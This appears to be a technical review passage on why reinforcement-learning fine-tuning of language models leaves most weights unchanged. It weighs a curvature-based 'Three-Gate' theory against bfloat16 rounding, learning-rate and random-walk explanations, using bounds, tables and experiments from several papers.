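A direction has high curvature if a small movement along it changes the output a lot, and it is flat if the output hardly changes. Let *K* be the largest KL divergence that one step may cause, and μ the lowest curvature among the directions that the step uses. Then ½μ‖Δ‖² can be at most ½ΔᵀFΔ, which can be at most about *K*, so

‖Δ‖ ≤ √(2*K*/μ), up to a small correction.

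Here ‖Δ‖ is the length of the update, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If *K* is 0.005, the update can be at most 0.01 long when μ is 100 and at most 1 long when μ is 0.01.

The first proposition requires the target to be close to the current model, which common RL settings don't guarantee. As β approaches zero, q̃ keeps only the correct answers, as the filter in rejection sampling does. The divergence of q̃ from a model that is right a quarter of the time is about 1.4, which is too large for a small-step approximation. A real optimizer step covers only a little of this distance, but that is because of the learning rate rather than the target.

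Zhu and colleagues set β to zero in most of their runs and rely on clipping, for which they give a separate bound. The bound assumes that every token's probability stays within a factor of 1 ± ε of its old value. Clipping doesn't enforce this, since it only removes the incentive to move probabilities further outside that range. It also has no effect on the first of the four updates for each batch, when the old and new probabilities are the same. In a DAPO run without a KL penalty, the KL divergence from the starting model rose steadily, which is consistent with a series of small steps but doesn't show what kept them small.

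The learning rate sets a simpler limit on the size of the update. If Adam moves each of 1.5 billion weights by 10⁻⁶, the update has length 10⁻⁶ × √(1.5×10⁹), or about 0.04, regardless of how much the output changes. Zhu and colleagues estimate neither *K* nor μ, so it is unclear whether √(2*K*/μ) is ever the tighter limit.

They also assume that μ is positive for the directions the update uses. It can't be positive for all directions, because the Fisher information is zero along any direction that leaves the model's output exactly the same, such as the rotations of attention matrices in one of their experiments. The bound on length covers an update only if the update has no component in such directions, and they do not check this for Adam.

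Both propositions limit the size of a single step. If a thousand steps all point the same way, the total movement can be a thousand times that limit. Gate I therefore can't explain a small overall change without some further reason why RL's steps don't accumulate.

### Gate II: a preference for some directions

Gate II is the part of the theory that is meant to explain where updates go. It relies on the singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

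*W* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each piece takes the part of the input along the direction *vᵢ*, multiplies it by the singular value *σᵢ*, and outputs the result along the direction *uᵢ*. The list of singular values, from largest to smallest, is the matrix's spectrum. The pieces with the largest singular values have the strongest effect on the output, and their directions are called the principal directions.

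Zhu and colleagues apply a theorem that Per-Åke Wedin published in 1972. Let *W*₀ be the matrix before a step, *W*₊ the matrix after it, and Δ*W* the difference. Let γ_*k* = σ_*k* − σ_(*k*+1) be the gap between the *k*-th singular value of *W*₀ and the next one. Then

‖sin Θ(*U_k*(*W*₀), *U_k*(*W*₊))‖₂ ≤ ‖Δ*W*‖₂ / γ_*k* ≤ √(2δ_*W*/μ_*W*) / γ_*k*.

*U_k* is the space spanned by the top *k* output directions, Θ is the set of angles between the old space and the new one, and ‖Δ*W*‖₂ is the largest factor by which Δ*W* can stretch any input. δ_*W* and μ_*W* are the counterparts of *K* and μ for this one matrix. The same inequality holds for the input directions. So the principal directions can rotate only slightly if the update is small compared with the gap. An update with ‖Δ*W*‖₂ = 0.01 and a gap of 0.5 allows a rotation of at most about 1.1 degrees. Also, no singular value can change by more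 than ‖Δ*W*‖₂.

Zhu and colleagues conclude from these limits that RL steps tend to preserve the pretrained structure and favour directions of low curvature. The claim about structure follows if the steps are small enough, but the claim about curvature does not, because the limits hold for any Δ*W* of the same size, whether it comes from RL, SFT or random noise. Even a small update aimed at the principal directions would satisfy them. When the gap between neighbouring singular values is smaller than ‖Δ*W*‖₂, the limit on the sine is above 1 and therefore excludes nothing.

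For curvature to select a direction, some part of the training procedure has to shrink the step where curvature is high. The basic policy gradient does the reverse. Its slope along a direction *u* of length 1 is the average of *A* · (*s*·*u*), where *A* is the advantage of an answer and *s* is the gradient of its log-probability. The curvature along *u* is the average of (*s*·*u*)². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

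(slope along *u*)² ≤ E[*A*²] · (curvature along *u*).

The reward gradient is therefore almost zero along flat directions, and it can be steep only along directions with high curvature. Natural gradient descent corrects for this by dividing the gradient by the Fisher matrix, which lengthens the steps in flat directions. GRPO with AdamW does not make this correction. AdamW does enlarge the steps of weights with small gradients, but it scales each weight separately, without taking the singular directions into account.

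The share of weights that change also depends on the optimizer. Mukherjee and colleagues found that this share differed between SGD and AdamW, and the gap persisted when they added momentum to SGD or replaced AdamW with RMSProp, which also rescales each weight's step. The pretrained structure was the same for all four optimizers, so it can't by itself determine the share.

### Gate III: rounding of small changes

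Gate III is the rounding threshold of bf16, which Zhu and colleagues describe as a lens. RL makes only tiny changes outside its preferred regions, and rounding hides them, so a bias in direction looks like sparsity. Most of the sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate, and they take this as evidence that sparsity is not the basic phenomenon.

They state the threshold for a single step, although with 32-bit master weights it applies to the accumulated movement.

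They also argue that precision alone can't explain sparsity, because their training software keeps the optimizer's state and gradient sums in 32 bits. But the software still rounds the weights when it makes the bf16 copy. Miahi and Belilovsky's rival account explains sparsity using only the spacing between bf16 values and RL's low learning rates, neither of which depends on the singular directions of the pretrained weights.

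Hu and colleagues adopt the Three-Gate Theory to explain their measurements, but its geometric part plays little role in their conclusion, which attributes the sparsity to small steps and low precision. Rounding and step size are enough to explain why so many weights stay unchanged, so the case for geometry depends on whether it predicts which weights change.

### How much the spectrum changes

Zhu and colleagues tested Gate II by comparing weight matrices before and after training. For Qwen3-8B, they used a public pipeline in which RL followed SFT. They measured the angles between the old and new principal directions, and the spectral drift, which is the norm of the change in the singular values divided by the norm of the original values. RL left the spectra nearly identical and rotated the principal directions very little, while SFT produced much larger rotations and drifts. The same contrast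 appeared in the 1.5-billion-parameter model after long RL training and in the two Qwen3-14B models with matched accuracy.

Shen and colleagues repeated these measurements on their own Qwen3-8B runs and reported approximate values. They also included on-policy distillation, in which the model generates the answers, as in RL, and a stronger "teacher" model provides a training signal for every token.

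| Measure | SFT | On-policy distillation | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights unchanged | 8.1% | 51.6% | 77.2% |
| Rotation in a representative layer | Above 10° | About 1° | Below 0.5° |
| Spectral drift, order of magnitude | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁵, falling to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Training steps | About 5,400 | 299 | 1,023 |

SFT started with ten times the learning rate of RLVR and ran for about five times as many steps, so its weights could move much further. The size of an update limits spectral drift, which cannot exceed the length of the change in a matrix divided by the length of the matrix. If RL moves a matrix by a thousandth of its length, the drift is at most 0.001, whatever the direction of the change.

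A random update of that length would cause far less drift than the maximum. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, only about one part in 4,096 of a random update's squared length changes the singular values directly, so the drift is about 1/√4096, or 1/64, of the update's relative length. For a relative length of 0.001, this gives 1.6×10⁻⁵, the same order of magnitude as the drift Shen and colleagues report for RLVR. Shiromani measured relative lengths between 0.0006 and 0.0015 for RL on Olmo-3-7B, against about 0.15 for SFT. The drift and the lengths come from different models, so the match is only rough. Still, RL's stable spectrum can't be treated as evidence of steering without comparing it with the effect of a random update of the same length.

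On-policy distillation is a better comparison with RLVR, because both runs started from the same SFT model and used the same learning rate and no KL penalty. Distillation changed more weights and rotated the principal directions further in fewer steps. The learning rate and the starting geometry can't explain that difference, and the obvious candidate is the teacher's signal. Shen and colleagues also tried training on answers written by the teacher instead of the model. The update became somewhat longer, but the number of directions that accounted for most of it hardly changed. This is some evidence against Gate I, which derives its limit from on-policy training, although they did not report how many weights changed in this variant.

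Zhu and colleagues also ran the spectral tests on six models trained with RL as agents, for tasks such as web research, software engineering and online shopping, and on two Llama 3 models tuned on human preferences with DPO and SimPO. The spectra again barely changed, and the rotations were small. They see this as a sign that the bias extends beyond RLVR. But DPO and SimPO learn from stored answers, so the proof for on-policy steps doesn't cover them, and small updates would produce the same result whatever their cause.

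### Which weights change

Gate II's more specific prediction concerns individual weights. Finding all the directions of high curvature in a large reasoning model would take too much compute, so Zhu and colleagues use principal weights as a proxy. They approximate a weight matrix by summing the largest components of its singular value decomposition, and the principal weights are the entries with the largest absolute values in that approximation. The method comes from work on SFT by Liu and colleagues, who found that perturbing these weights sharply reduced a model's reasoning performance.

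If the changed weights were chosen at random, a set containing a fraction α of a matrix's weights would contain, on average, a fraction α of the changed ones. Zhu and colleagues found that, across layers, the principal weights made up less of the changed weights than this chance level, and the smallest weights made up more. Some weights are in both sets, because an entry can be small in the full matrix and still large in its low-rank approximation. Removing these weights from the principal set further reduced its overlap with the changed weights.

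Shen and colleagues' runs show the same pattern. After RLVR, 73.5% of the changed weights were among the smallest, compared with 53.6% after on-policy distillation and 31.9% after SFT. Their text gives the chance level as 30%, but an appendix gives a default of 50%. The SFT figure suggests that 30% is right. SFT changed 92.7% of the weights, so at least 46% of the changed weights must be in the smallest half, which is more than the reported 31.9%.

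Both results would follow from rounding alone, without any effect of curvature. Because the rounding threshold grows with a weight's size, small weights are overrepresented among the changed ones even if every master weight moves equally far. Principal weights tend to be large, since the low-rank approximation keeps most of the matrix's large values, so they are underrepresented. Zhu and colleagues accept this explanation for the small weights, which they describe as having low resistance to tiny updates.

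Removing the small weights from the principal set doesn't separate the two explanations, because the remaining principal weights are larger on average, and rounding would also cause fewer of them to change. A better test would compare principal weights with other weights of the same size, or measure how far the master weights moved before rounding. Zhu and colleagues report neither, but they do have a different kind of evidence. When they rotated the weights of selected layers without changing the model's output, the overlap between runs fell to chance in those layers.

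They also tested the theory by forcing RL towards the principal directions with PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that starts its low-rank adapter from the largest singular values and directions of each matrix. They compared PiSSA with standard LoRA on the 1.5-billion-parameter model at three ranks and three learning rates for 200 steps, and repeated the comparison at one rank on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. PiSSA brought no clear gain over LoRA and often collapsed early at the higher learning rates. Gate II predicts this, but a step can also move the model further in PiSSA than in LoRA. A LoRA adapter is the product of two small matrices, one of which starts at zero. In PiSSA both start from large values, so the same learning rate can change their product more. Comparing runs in which the product changes by the same amount would show whether the direction caused the collapse.

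### Measurements of curvature

Shiromani's paper measures the Fisher curvature that Zhu and colleagues replaced with a proxy. It cites their work but does not set out to test Gate II. Shiromani takes the direction from a model's weights before training to its weights afterwards and computes how strongly a tiny movement in that direction changes the model's next-token probabilities on a fixed text. The paper's central measure, leverage, is this result divided by the same quantity for random directions. A leverage of 1 means that a tiny movement in the update's direction has no more effect than random noise of the same length.

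RL updates lay in directions of high curvature. In released models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the leverage of RL updates was between 388 and 1,508, compared with about 5 for SFT updates. Gate II would suggest lower leverage for RL than for SFT, because it steers RL updates toward directions of low curvature.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they look, for two reasons. First, most directions in a model with billions of weights are nearly flat, so any update that teaches the model something should have a leverage well above 1. Second, the released SFT models had moved at least about a hundred times as far as the RL models, and leverage in SFT falls as the weights move.

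Shiromani accounted for the difference in distance by comparing controlled SFT and GRPO runs on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model after each had moved the weights by about 0.13% of their length. Leverage was between 35 and 59 for SFT, depending on the learning rate, and 256 for GRPO, so RL changed the model's output several times as much per unit of movement. However, the training data also differed, with SFT using general chat data and GRPO using school mathematics problems.

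Shiromani also used these runs to measure how strongly the larger changes within each matrix tended to fall on weights with above-average curvature, where chance would give a value of 1. For GRPO with 32-bit master weights, the value was between 1.28 and 1.50, a mild tendency toward sensitive weights. For SFT it was mostly below 1. If RL steered around sensitive weights and SFT targeted them, the value should be below 1 for GRPO and above 1 for SFT.

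Rounding can distort this measure considerably. When Shiromani ran SFT at a low learning rate without a 32-bit master copy, so that only the smallest weights could move, the value rose to between 10 and 14. Rounding can create a relation between updates and curvature that is absent from the training signal. The result is also hard to reconcile with treating small weights as a safe, low-curvature region, since the small weights that moved in this model had far higher curvature than their matrices' average.

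These measurements come from a single-author preprint, and most of the controlled runs used a very small model. Shiromani evaluated curvature on 51,000 tokens of web, chat, mathematics and code text, whereas Gate II concerns the answers the model writes during RL. Leverage also does not measure how much of an update lies along the principal directions of each matrix. Closing both gaps would take little compute, because measuring one direction takes about as much as three forward passes through the model.

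## The view that small updates are rounded away in bfloat16

In this view, Adam computes a nonzero update for almost every weight at almost every step of RL, but most of the updates are too small to change a bf16 number. The sparsity would then result from the number format and the learning rate, rather than from anything special about the training data or the pretrained model. Miahi and Belilovsky give the fullest version of this argument. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) had reached the same view five months earlier in *RL's Razor*, based on one experiment in which the sparsity disappeared when they trained in 32-bit numbers.

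In the usual setup with 32-bit master weights, rounding delays small updates but does not erase them. Gao and Gao put the delay at 50 to 150 steps for the Qwen3-1.7B model.

### How far a weight must move

Let *w*₀ be a weight in a released bf16 checkpoint and *u* the net change in its master weight since training began. Rounding to nearest picks the closer of two neighbouring bf16 values, so the boundary between them lies halfway. The master weight starts exactly on *w*₀, and therefore

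|*u*| < gap(*w*₀)/2 implies that the stored value is still *w*₀.

For a weight with magnitude between 2^*e* and 2^(*e*+1), half the gap between adjacent bfloat16 values is 2^(*e*−8), which is |*w*₀|/256 at the bottom of the interval and falls towards |*w*₀|/512 at the top. The gap just below an exact power of two is half as wide as the gap just above it, so a weight at a power of two has to move |*w*₀|/256 away from zero but only |*w*₀|/512 towards it.

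Nazemi and colleagues at NVIDIA measured the weights in the main layers of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from its R1 reasoning model. Half of the weights were between 0.012 and 0.045, with a median of 0.025. At the median, the threshold is 6.1×10⁻⁵, which takes about 61 full Adam steps in one direction to reach at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The next boundary is a whole gap further on and takes another 122 steps to reach.

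In practice the wait is usually longer, because noise in the gradient shortens Adam's steps. Miahi and Belilovsky's rule of thumb is that the average step is about |μ|/√(μ² + σ²) times the learning rate, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the weight's gradient. If σ is three times |μ|, the average step is about 0.32 times the learning rate, and the wait grows from 61 steps to about 190.

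The threshold depends on how many mantissa bits the format has. Each extra bit halves it. For a weight of 0.025 and full steps of 10⁻⁶, the figures are:

| Format | Mantissa bits | Threshold | Steps in one direction before the value changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 23 | 9.3×10⁻¹⁰ | 1 |
| FP16 | 10 | 7.6×10⁻⁶ | 8 |
| bf16 | 7 | 6.1×10⁻⁵ | About 61 |
| FP8 (E4M3 variant) | 3 | 9.8×10⁻⁴ | About 980 |

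The FP8 row doesn't include the scaling factors that software normally applies to numbers this coarse. In FP32, a normal step is about a thousand times the threshold, so even a tiny fraction of one changes the stored weight.

The same arithmetic shows which weights can change in a single step. At the first step, Adam's running averages contain only one gradient, so the update to nearly every weight is as large as the learning rate. With a rate of 10⁻⁶, only weights smaller than about 0.0005 in magnitude can change. Miahi and Belilovsky used a rate of 3×10⁻⁶, for which they put the typical cutoff at about 0.0008. Between 94.8% and 97.6% of the weights in their five models are larger than that. Even if every update reached their theoretical maximum of ten times the learning rate, the cutoff would be about 0.0077, below the median weight in all five models.

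These cutoffs are exact only at the start. As training goes on, master weights drift off the bf16 grid, and some end up so close to a rounding boundary that a small update changes the stored value. Suppose the master weights near 0.025 are spread evenly between boundaries. The probability that a step of 10⁻⁶ moves a weight across a boundary is then 10⁻⁶ divided by the gap between boundaries, or 0.8%. If a thousand such weights all moved by 10⁻⁶, only about eight stored values would change. Per-step sparsity can therefore exceed 99% even if every master weight moves at every step.

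### How many stored values change per step

Miahi and Belilovsky trained five instruction-tuned models with GRPO on competition mathematics problems: three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 4-billion-parameter Gemma. They trained each model with four random seeds, for 400 steps per run, without a KL penalty or weight decay. In every model, about 99% of the bf16 weights stayed exactly the same from one step to the next. This share varied by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points over a run, and no step changed more than 2% of the weights.

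The learning rate rose from zero to its full value over the first 20 steps of each run, which provides a check on its role. Sparsity began near 100%, fell to about 98% as the rate reached its peak, and recovered to between 99% and 99.5% within another 20 to 30 steps. Sparsity fell because a higher learning rate makes updates larger, so more of them exceed the rounding threshold. Miahi and Belilovsky attribute the recovery to Adam, whose average of recent gradients reacts to a change faster than its average of their squares, so that steps are too long only briefly.

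The paper is unclear about whether its main results used 32-bit master weights. The main text describes them, but an appendix calls the main results "pure BF16". Without master weights, most updates would be rounded away at every step, so high sparsity would be expected. The same appendix reports a run of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that certainly had a 32-bit master copy, and more than 99.4% of its bf16 weights stayed the same at each step. The result therefore holds in the standard setup with master weights, at least for that model.

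After 32 steps, fewer than 3% of the weights differed from their values at the start of the interval. If each step had changed a random 1% of the weights, chosen independently, about 27% would have differed. Most changes must therefore fall on weights that had changed recently, or undo an earlier change. The threshold predicts some of this repetition, since the smallest weights can change at almost every step while a typical weight seldom does.

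Miahi and Belilovsky varied how often the model generated new training answers, from every step to every 32 steps, and per-step sparsity never fell below 98.5%. This fits the rounding account, but it is weak evidence against the view that familiar data cause the sparsity, because text the model generated 32 small steps earlier is still very familiar to it.

Gao and Gao used a lower learning rate, 10⁻⁶, and found slightly fewer changes. Between 0.4% and 0.5% of the served weights in Qwen3-1.7B changed per step. They also measured the ratio of Adam's two running averages, which sets the length of each weight's step and which Miahi and Belilovsky had not measured. Combining those lengths with the thresholds predicts that between 0.3% and 0.7% of the weights should change. The measured range falls within the predicted one, which is good evidence that rounding and step size determine how many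 weights change per step, since the prediction does not use the familiarity of the text or the singular directions of the weights.

Nazemi and colleagues ran the best-controlled comparison of number formats. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 1,460 competition problems in bf16 and in FP16, with the same learning rate. They also made the trainer and the sampler compute bit-identical probabilities, so that a mismatch between the two could not affect the results. The model wrote 4,096 answers, which the software split into four batches, one for each optimizer step.

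| Optimizer step | Changed since the start, bf16 | Changed since the start, FP16 | FP16 changes per bf16 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58% | 4.65% | 8.0 |
| 2 | 0.77% | 6.14% | 8.0 |
| 3 | 1.07% | 8.49% | 7.9 |
| 4 | 1.16% | 9.21% | 7.9 |

After four steps, 98.84% of the weights were still unchanged in bf16 and 90.79% in FP16. At every step, about eight times as many weights had changed in FP16 as in bf16, which matches FP16's rounding thresholds being eight times lower. Both runs used the same pretrained model and the same problems, so those cannot explain the difference.

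The published weight sizes also allow a rough check of the absolute numbers. A quarter of the weights are smaller than 0.012. If those were spread evenly down to zero, about 1% of all weights would be small enough to change in the first bf16 step, and about 8% in the first FP16 step. The measured shares are 0.6% and 4.7%, so both estimates are too high by a factor of about 1.75. That is reasonable for a calculation that uses one quartile and assumes every weight takes a full step.

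The factor of eight does not hold in the GRPO run that Hu and colleagues measured in several formats, where 2.4% of the weights changed between transfers in FP16 and 0.6% in bf16, a ratio of four. The formats still rank in the order expected from the thresholds. Miahi and Belilovsky projected from the thresholds that about 99.7% of weights would stay the same per step in FP8. Hu and colleagues measured 99.9%, although in a different model and between weight transfers rather than single steps.

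### Whether most weights are ever updated

Mukherjee and colleagues described the 72% of weights that never changed across their saved PRIME checkpoints as untouched, and Zhu and colleagues take them to mean that those weights had zero gradients. Direct measurements contradict that explanation. Miahi and Belilovsky counted the gradient entries that were exactly zero and found fewer than 1% at any point in training, whichever model, learning rate or number of updates per batch they used. About 99% of the weights therefore received a nonzero gradient at a step in which about 99% of the stored values stayed the same. (The appendix with the gradient counts gives the second figure as about 97%, without explaining the difference.)

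A weight with a nonzero gradient may still barely move. Adam's formula contains a small constant ε, normally 10⁻⁸, and a gradient far below it produces a tiny step. At a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁶, a steady gradient of 10⁻¹² would move a weight by only 3×10⁻¹⁰ per step. Miahi and Belilovsky think such gradients are rare in RL, but they report only how many gradient entries were zero, not the distribution of their sizes.

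Typical gradients are probably well above Adam's ε. If the gradient of a model with 1.5 billion weights has norm 0.1, a typical entry is about 2.6×10⁻⁶, or 260 times ε, and ε shortens the step by less than 1%. A weight whose gradient is zero at one step usually still gets an update, because Adam's running average includes earlier gradients.

Counts of the master weights support the same conclusion. In Hu and colleagues' run, 99.5% of the FP32 master weights changed between transfers. Gao and Gao cite a similar result for on-policy distillation from several teachers, where 97% of the master weights changed but only 7% to 11% of their bf16 copies did. Distillation is a different training method, but it also trains the model on its own answers, takes small steps and uses a bf16 copy of the weights.

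So the claim that RL never updates most weights is wrong for the usual setup with Adam.

### What rounding withholds from the model

Gao and Gao tested whether the weight changes hidden by rounding are just harmless noise, using logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. They took one optimizer step at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and compared two versions of Qwen3-1.7B on the same 64 puzzles. The version that generated its answers from unrounded 32-bit weights rose from 17% correct to 84%. The version with bf16 weights stayed at 19% through three successive steps.

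Sampling error on 64 puzzles is about five percentage points, far too small to explain that gap. The size of the effect may be specific to this task, since few RL tasks show such a large gain from a single step. The experiment still shows that weight changes below the rounding threshold can add up to a large change in a model's output. The output depends on all the weights together, so more than a billion coordinated changes can matter even if none is large enough to alter its own weight's bf16 value.

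Gao and Gao also tried Muon, an optimizer that evens out the update across the directions of each weight matrix. Its updates are nearly the same size for every weight, so few are unusually large, and at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ almost none crossed a rounding boundary. On the puzzles, the model that generated the answers barely changed for the first 20 steps. The thresholds thus predict what happens to the stored weights even when the update rule differs from Adam's.

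Nazemi and colleagues simulated formats with the eight exponent bits of bf16 but with eight, nine or ten mantissa bits instead of seven. With each added bit, training reached a given reward in fewer iterations, and the format with ten mantissa bits closely matched FP16, which has the same number. That format kept bf16's range of values, which is wider than FP16's, so the match indicates that FP16's advantage over bf16 came from its finer spacing. Both groups then replace ordinary rounding with stochastic rounding, which preserves small updates on average.

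### The float32 rerun

Shenfeld and colleagues studied why RL makes a model forget less of its earlier abilities than SFT does. They tested whether the sparsity that Mukherjee and colleagues had reported could explain the difference. Their language-model experiments used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, science questions or tool use. Training in bfloat16 gave sparse updates, but the same training in float32 gave identical performance with no sparsity.

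Switching to 32-bit numbers removed the sparsity while the model, data and algorithm stayed the same. If most weights had received no update, they would have stayed unchanged in 32-bit too. Weight decay can't explain why every weight changed, because the language-model runs didn't use it. In this setting, RL also reached the same performance when every stored weight changed.

Shenfeld and colleagues describe the experiment in one short paragraph and leave out details that affect its interpretation, including the task and the percentage of unchanged weights in each format. They also used learning rates between 10⁻⁵ and 5×10⁻⁵, at least ten times the usual rate for RL. At those rates, a weight of 0.025 would cross its threshold after two to seven full steps in one direction, so a run with 32-bit master weights should lose much of its sparsity quickly unless the steps mostly cancel out.

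One possible explanation is that the bf16 runs had no master copy of the weights. The paper describes updates below the threshold as "effectively causing no update at all", which is true only if rounding discards them at each step, but it does not state whether the runs used master weights. If they did not, the comparison shows what happens when rounding discards small updates. The more common case, in which rounding delays them, needs a separate test. Hu and colleagues' count of the master weights that moved is a partial test of that case.

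The finding that bf16 learns more slowly than FP16 can be consistent with "identical performance", because Nazemi and colleagues compared how many iterations a model needs to reach a given reward. On two sets of competition problems, their bf16 models started behind and usually caught up later in training.

A more basic limit is that a count of changed FP32 weights can show the updates are not zero but cannot measure how evenly they are spread. For a weight of 0.025, the FP32 threshold is about 10⁻⁹, and the count treats a change just above that the same as one a hundred thousand times larger.

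Two hypothetical updates to a model whose weights are all near 0.025 show why sparsity measured in bf16 can be misleading. The first moves every weight by 10⁻⁵. The second moves 1% of the weights by 10⁻⁴ and the rest by 10⁻⁷. In FP32, both updates change every weight. In bf16, the first changes no weights, because every movement is below the rounding threshold. The second changes only the 1% that moved by 10⁻⁴, which account for 99.99% of the update's squared length. Both updates are therefore at least 99% sparse in bf16, but only the second is concentrated in a small subnetwork.

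The float32 rerun therefore rules out the idea that only a subnetwork of weights receives updates, but it does not show whether some weights move much further than others, so both sides can cite it. Miahi and Belilovsky take it as support for their rounding account, while Zhu and colleagues take it as confirmation that sparsity is only a visible effect of a bias in where the larger updates go. Shenfeld and colleagues also report that the weight changes had full rank under every training method, but rank does not measure the size of the changes either.

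A more informative measurement would be the share of the FP32 update's total squared length that comes from the largest 1% or 10% of changes. Dividing each change by its weight's bf16 rounding threshold would show whether the weights that appear unchanged moved about as far as the others or hardly moved at all.

### Why rounding alone cannot explain the final checkpoint

Zhu and colleagues argue that precision can't be the whole explanation. Their objection is strongest at the end of a run, when small updates have had time to accumulate in 32-bit numbers. They conclude that a weight can still be unchanged at that point only if some consistent bias in training has confined the visible changes to other weights.

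An account that considers only single steps has serious trouble explaining long runs, because small updates can add up. If each weight moved by 10⁻⁶ in the same direction for 1,000 steps, it would travel 10⁻³, about sixteen times the threshold for a weight of 0.025. Only weights larger than about 0.5 could stay unchanged, and at least 95% of the weights in the five models that Miahi and Belilovsky examined are smaller than 0.06, so nearly every stored value should change. Yet after more than 3,000 steps of RL, a descendant of the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model still had over a third of its stored weights unchanged.

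Miahi and Belilovsky's calculation concerns consecutive steps, because they wanted to know how much data a trainer must send to the machines that generate answers. They note that master weights can eventually cross a rounding boundary. Endpoint sparsity also depends on each weight's net change over the whole run. The bf16 threshold determines whether that change is visible, but it can't explain why the change is so small.

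However, the objection does not establish the bias that Zhu and colleagues propose. A master weight would also stay close to its starting value if its steps kept reversing direction, even if training favoured no part of the network. The rounding account would then only need to add an explanation of why steps cancel more in RL than in SFT.

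## Why weights move less in RL than in SFT

All three accounts now agree that bf16 hides small changes. In 2025, Mukherjee and colleagues described most weights as untouched, but in 2026 they wrote that the gradients would almost certainly not be sparse at unlimited precision and that rounding suppresses the small updates. The accounts still differ on why net movement is smaller in RL. The 32-bit master weights add up every update, so rounding alone doesn't explain why most weights stay within their rounding thresholds during RL but move past them during SFT. Possible causes are the learning rate, the length of training, the optimizer, and how consistently the training signal pushes each weight in one direction.

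### How steps add up

How far a weight moves depends on whether the steps keep the same direction, as well as on their size. Suppose an optimizer moves a weight of 0.025 by 10⁻⁶ a thousand times. If every step goes in the same direction, the weight moves by 10⁻³, far past its rounding threshold of 6.1×10⁻⁵. If each step goes up or down at random, the typical net movement is √1000 × 10⁻⁶, or about 3×10⁻⁵. That is about half the threshold, so the stored value probably looks unchanged.

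Real weights fall between these extremes. Let *s* be a weight's average step as a fraction of the learning rate η, so that *s* is 1 for a steady push and 0 for random steps. If the steps are otherwise independent and of full size, the typical net movement after *T* steps is

η · √(*T*(1 − *s*²) + *T*²*s*²).

The second term grows faster than the first, so in a long enough run it becomes larger even when the average push is weak. Over 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, an average push of one sixteenth of a full step is enough to move a weight of 0.025 to its threshold.

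Adam's running average of gradients hardly changes this estimate. When gradients fluctuate, averaging makes each step smaller, but it also spreads each gradient's effect over the following steps, so the total movement over hundreds of steps is nearly the same.

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate for a whole model. The weight sizes that Nazemi and colleagues measured in the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fit a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 0.037. On average, a weight keeps its stored value if it moves by less than about 1/360 of its size. If the net movements are also normally distributed, with standard deviation *D*, then

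share unchanged ≈ (2/π) · arctan(0.037 / (360 · *D*)).

For random steps, *D* is η√*T*, which gives these values:

| Optimizer steps | Random steps of 10⁻⁶ | Random steps of 10⁻⁵ | Steady steps of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270 | 90% unchanged | 36% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 81% | 20% | 0% |
| 3,000 | 69% | 12% | 0% |
| 8,000 | 54% | 7% | 0% |

If a weight's updates are in random directions, raising the learning rate tenfold has the same effect as training for a hundred times as many steps. If the updates were consistently in the same direction, even the low learning rates of RL would change nearly every weight within a few hundred steps.

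Some RL results are close to the random-walk estimate. In the 2026 experiments of Mukherjee and colleagues, AdamW at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ left 91.1% of the weights of Qwen3-1.7B unchanged after about 270 steps of mathematics (the estimate is 90%) and 86.7% after 500 steps of synthetic puzzles (the estimate is 86%). The agreement is partly luck, because the estimates use weight sizes from another model. A median weight of 0.018 instead of 0.025 would lower them to 86% and 81%. The experiments also missed some changes, because they used an absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁵. Still, steps with no preferred direction can produce about as much sparsity as RL shows, without any mechanism that confines the updates to part of the network.

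### Learning rate

The comparisons that established the contrast between RL and SFT did not hold the learning rate fixed. Mukherjee and colleagues give no learning rates for the public SFT checkpoints in their 2025 survey.

Shen and colleagues do report their learning rates, and the difference is large enough to account for most of the contrast in how many weights changed. If the rate in their SFT run fell linearly from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, a random walk of the same length would leave about 14% of the weights unchanged, compared with the 8.1% they measured. For their RLVR run, the estimate is 81% and the measured value is 77.2%. A long run at a high learning rate would change most weights even without a consistent push, so the large share of changed weights in this SFT run is not good evidence that SFT pushes weights more consistently than RL does, although it may well do so.

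When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. They don't report the higher rate or the share of weights that still looked unchanged, so the size of the effect is unknown. Larger steps would carry more weights past their thresholds whether or not the pretrained model steers those steps, so the test shows only that the missing changes were small.

The share of served weights that change in a single step is nearly proportional to the learning rate. Gao and Gao calculate from step lengths they measured in Qwen3-1.7B that lowering the rate from 10⁻⁶ to 3×10⁻⁷ would cut this share from 0.3–0.7% to 0.13%.

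The PPO runs of Mukherjee and colleagues allow an unplanned comparison of two learning rates. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward an answer will earn. The critic's learning rate was 10⁻⁵ and the policy's was 10⁻⁶. Both networks used AdamW and trained on answers the policy wrote. For the 8-billion-parameter model, training changed 61.1% of the critic's weights and 12.1% of the policy's. If both networks took random steps, multiplying the policy's movement by ten would raise its share of changed weights to about 70%. The tenfold difference in learning rate could therefore explain the whole gap, although the critic also has a different objective. The familiarity of the text can't explain the gap, because both networks trained on the same answers.

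In Miahi and Belilovsky's GRPO runs, training stayed stable only at low learning rates, up to about 5×10⁻⁶, and at those rates most single updates disappear in rounding. On their account, RL causes sparse updates indirectly, by limiting how large a step the experimenter can take.

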